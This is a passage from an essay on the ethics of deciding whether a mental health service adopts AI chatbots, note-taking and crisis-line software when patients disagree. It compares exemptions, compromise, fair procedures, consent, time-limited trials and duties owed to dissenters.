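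Critics think New Jersey went too far. *Brain Death and Matters of Conscience* (2021), a conference paper from CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre, argues that a weaker duty of "reasonable accommodation" is enough to protect religious liberty. New York and California have such duties, under which hospitals must give a family some time but can then withdraw support. *Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death* notes that New Jersey in effect has two definitions of death for two populations, and that only religious reasons qualify for its exemption. By contrast, *The Case for Reasonable Accommodation of Conscientious Objections to Declarations of Brain Death* argues that every state should follow New Jersey's model. A national attempt to revise the standard law, which included a proposal for a broader exemption, stalled in 2023 for lack of consensus.

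An exemption from automation should not copy the limit to religious objectors, because a person whom hospital staff once treated by force has at least as good a reason to refuse as a believer. A short grace period would not help much. A few days may let a family come to terms with a death, but therapy lasts for months. The insurance rule is the part most worth copying, since a right to refuse does little for a patient who loses her insurance by using it. Staff would also have to tell patients about the exemption. About a fifth of the hospital chaplaincy and ethics workers Son and Setta asked did not know that New Jersey's existed.

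Like separate care, though, an exemption would not satisfy the 40, because it changes the rule only for the people who claim it.

### A compromise that both sides think second best

Spang (2023), in *Compromise in Political Theory*, explains that people who reach a consensus have changed their minds, while people who compromise give something up but still think they were right. Zanetti (2011) similarly describes moral compromise as settling for an option one considers second-rate at best because the others involved could accept it.

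The philosopher Martin Benjamin defended compromise as "splitting the difference", a way for people who disagree to keep working together. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno hoped people would go further and come to the discussion without a fixed agenda and open to new views. But *Deciding Together?* reports that he accepted compromise as the best available outcome when a dispute is too entrenched.

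*Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress* quotes the bioethicist Richard Huxtable on the conditions that favour compromise, which include uncertainty about facts and values, scarce resources, a continuing relationship between opponents and a need to decide. A mental health service usually meets all of these conditions, and people who disagree may keep seeing each other there.

Spang distinguishes three ways to build a compromise. The parties can keep only what they all accept, which in the invented service might be clear labels and published staffing figures. They can take something from each side, such as adopting AI notes and triage but not the chatbot. Or they can replace the disputed options with something nobody had proposed, such as a night telephone line staffed by people. The third is the most attractive if the service can pay for it, because it could give many supporters the help they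 wanted at 3 a.m.

Dropping the chatbot is a more doubtful compromise. The 40 objectors would still live with two tools they think are wrong, and the supporters would lose one they want. The philosopher Simon May argues that moral compromise is justified only for practical reasons, because it always involves giving up something one believes to be right. An objector could accept the compromise for such reasons, since removing one tool is better than removing none, without calling it fair.

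A compromise may also harm people who had no part in negotiating it. Spang discusses an argument by another theorist, Ford, that a compromise should be judged partly by its effect on third parties. If patient representatives agree to give up the chatbot, those harmed most could be people too ill to attend the meeting or people who join the waiting list next year. Supporters may give up their own use of a safe tool for the sake of peace, but their representatives should be reluctant to give it up on behalf of someone who has no other help.

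### A fair procedure

If people cannot agree on the answer, they may still agree on how to reach one. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, starts from disputes over scarce treatment, in which reasonable people differ on matters such as how much priority the worst off should have. With James Sabin, he proposed four conditions for a fair decision:

1. **Publicity.** The reasons for the decision are open to everyone it affects.
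2. **Relevance.** They are reasons that fair-minded people looking for terms they can all justify would accept as relevant.
3. **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

A decision that meets these conditions can be legitimate even if it is wrong. Nyrup compares it to a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial, which people can accept even if they think the defendant did it. He applies the conditions to digital health and rejects both a veto for one stubborn person and simple majority rule. In the 1980s, for example, gay activists at first resisted the reporting of HIV infections by name, because a leak could expose patients to discrimination. In his view, a fair decision had to respond to their reason but did not have to adopt their position.

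A committee at the invented service could meet all four conditions and either adopt the tools with an exemption or reject the chatbot. But the conditions rule out some ways of deciding, such as signing the contract before consulting patients.

Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the relevance condition excludes too little. Many considerations count as relevant and nothing ranks them, so decision-makers may let small benefits to many people outweigh a large loss to a few. They also have to rely on intuition, which can hide habit and vested interests. This is a serious problem for the refusers, because a committee could publish relevant reasons and still decide that 12 more minutes of clinician time for every patient are worth more than human-only care for 100. A guaranteed exemption would remove that possibility, so the service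 should settle the exemption before the committee weighs anything else.

The condition may also exclude too much. If an objector's real reason is religious, the committee may not count it as relevant. The committee should hear and answer her reason anyway, because she has little cause to accept a decision made without considering it.

The committee's membership also matters. Daniels reports that in one study a single lay member of a heart committee was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee. A token member who refuses automation would probably be no more effective. Nyrup suggests going beyond the original four conditions and encouraging members to question whether a technology addresses the right problem.

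### Authority by permission alone

H. Tristram Engelhardt, an American philosopher and physician, thought that even a fair procedure assumes more agreement than exists. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1996), he wrote about "moral strangers", people who share too few moral premises to settle a dispute by argument. He argued that the only authority left between them is the permission of the people involved.

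On this view the 60 may refuse the tools, the 700 may accept them, and the 40 have no authority over anyone else's choice. Silence does not count as permission, so the service would have to ask the 200 indifferent patients before using the software in their care.

Requiring patients' permission does not entitle them to a therapist, so a clinic may offer only the software. A patient with money can go elsewhere, but if a patient depends on the only clinic in town, her agreement will reflect her lack of options more than her values. It is also unclear whose permission a public service needs to spend taxes that both sides have paid.

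Other people's permission can also affect her privacy. Nyrup warns that if enough patients share their data, software can often learn to infer highly personal information about those who refused.

### A trial with an end date

Doctors in intensive care sometimes agree with a family to continue a treatment for a set time and to stop if the patient has not improved in ways they specified beforehand. A health service could similarly run a chatbot for 12 months and agree to stop if patients who ask for a person get fewer therapist hours, if patients who refuse the chatbot start to wait longer, or if staff find a pattern of dangerous replies. Both sides would have to accept these grounds for stopping before seeing any results.

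This settlement is good for an objector who predicts that the chatbot will drive out therapists, because the year will give her evidence either way. Someone who thinks machine care is wrong in itself would regard the settlement as allowing a year of wrongdoing.

A trial in one service also provides little evidence about rare harms. If the chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000 each year, the chance that none of 700 users is seriously harmed in a year is 0.999^700, or about 50%. A year without serious harm is therefore not good evidence of safety unless the service pools its records with others.

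Running the trial may make the chatbot harder to withdraw, as therapists leave, managers spend the savings, and some patients come to rely on it. The service can protect itself by signing a short contract and keeping its therapists in post until the trial is over. It should also stop using the chatbot when the trial ends unless the committee approves it again, because a tool that continues by default will often stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it. Patients who have been using it would need warning and other support.

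### Why no default is neutral

Managers who face an impasse often leave things as they are while they decide what to do. In a service without the tools, this delay gives the 40 objectors what they want and harms patients who reach a crisis on the waiting list. Where a supplier has already switched on AI notes, delay favours the supporters.

Patients who express no choice raise the same problem. Suppose the 200 indifferent patients never reply. The service frees 1,400 clinician hours if it leaves the tools off until a patient agrees, and 1,800 if it leaves them on until a patient objects. If, as before, 50 patients heading for a crisis each need 30 of those hours, leaving the tools off frees enough time for 46 of them, and leaving them on frees enough for all 50. But leaving them on also means using software on 200 people who never agreed to it, some of whom might have minded had they understood.

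Asking every patient in person about recording would leave fewer who give no answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, say that good clinicians work through such conflicts with each patient's values instead of imposing a single ethical stance. For patients who still give no answer, the service has to compare the possible mistakes. If it records someone who would have refused, it can delete the file but cannot undo the listening. If it writes notes by hand for someone who would not have minded, it loses a few minutes, so recording should be off until the patient agrees. Using AI without prior agreement may be justified when a desperate person would otherwise get no reply.

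Before it starts, the chatbot should also tell patients that they can ask for a human therapist. This takes a few seconds of a willing patient's time and may be the only way a reluctant patient learns of the option.

### A therapy group of eight

Some choices cannot be made separately for each patient. Suppose seven members of a therapy group want AI to write the notes from a recording of each session, and one refuses. A microphone in the room will pick up her voice, and even if someone switches it off when she speaks, it will still record the others' replies to her.

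Separate provision works here only if refusers have another group to join. If the invented service randomly placed all 1,000 patients in groups of eight, about 71 of the 125 groups would contain at least one of the 100 refusers (1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57). If it put the refusers together, they would need only 13 groups. But therapists choose groups for clinical reasons, and it would be wrong to place a bereaved woman in a phobia group because she and its members share doubts about software.

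The service should first check whether the positions really conflict. The seven may want AI notes because they are tired of a therapist who looks at a notepad. In that case the therapist can put the notepad away, dictate notes on the seven to the software after the session, and write the refuser's notes by hand. The dictation must leave out what she said. This would satisfy most people who object only to AI notes about themselves. Someone who objects to AI notes about anyone would still dislike the arrangement, but the other members are entitled to decide about their own notes.

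Suppose the other seven members want a full recording so that they can reread what everyone said. They outvote her seven to one, but recording would force her to leave the group or let software process her disclosures, while not recording would deny each of them a convenience. Her complaint is by far the strongest, so the group should not record. Engelhardt's rule leads to the same answer, since the seven can give permission only for their own words. An appeal procedure would help her little if recording started before her appeal was decided, and a month's trial would subject her to the very thing she objects to.

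The refuser should not always win. If one member is losing her hearing and can follow the group only with live captions, she has at least as much at stake as the refuser. The therapist might use captioning that doesn't store anything, or find a person to type the captions. If neither solves the problem, one of the two members may have to move to another group, and the service should not assume it will be the refuser. What members knew when they joined also matters. Someone who chose a recorded group over an equally good unrecorded one has a weaker claim to stop the recording than someone who learned about it in week five.

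### One crisis line

Suppose a town can afford only one crisis line. On a typical night 60 people call, and the counsellors can speak to 40 of them. Software could also answer calls, but, as before, 10% of callers refuse to talk to it. The table shows what would happen under three arrangements, assuming refusers are spread evenly among the callers.

| Arrangement | Speak to a counsellor | Speak only to software | Speak to neither |
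|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors only | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Software answers every call, then passes on 40 | 40 | 14 | 6 |
| Counsellors answer first, software is offered to the rest | 40 | 18 | 2 |

Keeping the line human-only leaves 20 people with no reply, though it may look like the cautious choice. Having software answer every call drives away six callers who refuse to use it, about four of whom would otherwise have reached a counsellor. On these figures, offering software only to callers no counsellor can take does better than either, and those who refuse it can still hold for a person.

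The numbers don't measure urgency. If counsellors take calls in order, a suicidal person who calls late may get the software while a counsellor talks to someone who is lonely but safe. Software that answered first could move the urgent caller up the queue. Alternatively, counsellors could keep taking calls in order while the software answers the rest and alerts a counsellor to urgent ones. The counsellor would decide whether to interrupt a less urgent call. Without a link of this kind to a person, the software fails the minimum standard of safety and should not take crisis calls.

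The queue cannot be divided, so a caller who won't let software judge her urgency still needs a place in it. Because moving her to the front or back would reward or punish her for refusing, the fairest approach is to place her by when she called and have a counsellor ask her a quick question as soon as one is free.

Permission is hard to rely on here because a person in crisis may be in no state to compare options, although the service's own patients could record a preference beforehand. Two separate lines would respect everybody's wishes, but counsellors on one might sit idle while callers on the other went unanswered. A public decision made before anyone calls suits this case best. A time-limited trial would also help, because the service could tell within weeks, from the number of unanswered calls, whether the software was reaching people.

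The 40 would say the town should hire more counsellors, and they are right that this would be better. The town should also publish the number of callers answered only by software, so that nobody can treat the shortage as solved. But until the town hires more counsellors, following the 40 would leave 18 people a night with nobody to talk to, even though they were willing to talk to software.

### What is owed to the losing side

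A justified decision can still leave people worse off, or living with something they think is wrong. In *Moral craft*, Parker (2025) calls what remains after such a decision "moral residue". The service cannot remove this residue, but it still has duties to the people the decision went against.

The service owes the objectors reasons for its decision. Daniels argues that nobody should have to accept a decision that affects her well-being without knowing the grounds for it. Saying that "the committee considered all views" does not give those grounds. The service should say which of the objectors' arguments it accepted, which it rejected, and what evidence would have led it to decide differently.

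The record should include the objectors' dissent, in words they approve, and the number who dissented. It is most useful if it also includes their predictions, because anyone can check these later. For example, the objectors might expect therapist hours to fall by a tenth within two years.

Patients also need a way to appeal to people who did not make the original decision. They must be able to do so by telephone or on paper. If the harm would be hard to reverse, as with recording, the service should not use the tool in a patient's care until her appeal has been heard.

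The service should set a date to review the decision, within a year for a new tool and sooner if a ground for stopping its use arises. Objectors should be able to add questions to the review, but they cannot expect the service to reopen the matter every month on the same arguments, because the patients who rely on the tool also need some certainty.

The same applies when the supporters lose. If the service turns the chatbot down, it should explain why to the patient who wanted to use it at 3 a.m., show her that her disagreement is on record and tell her when she can ask again. It should also tell her what help is available at that hour.
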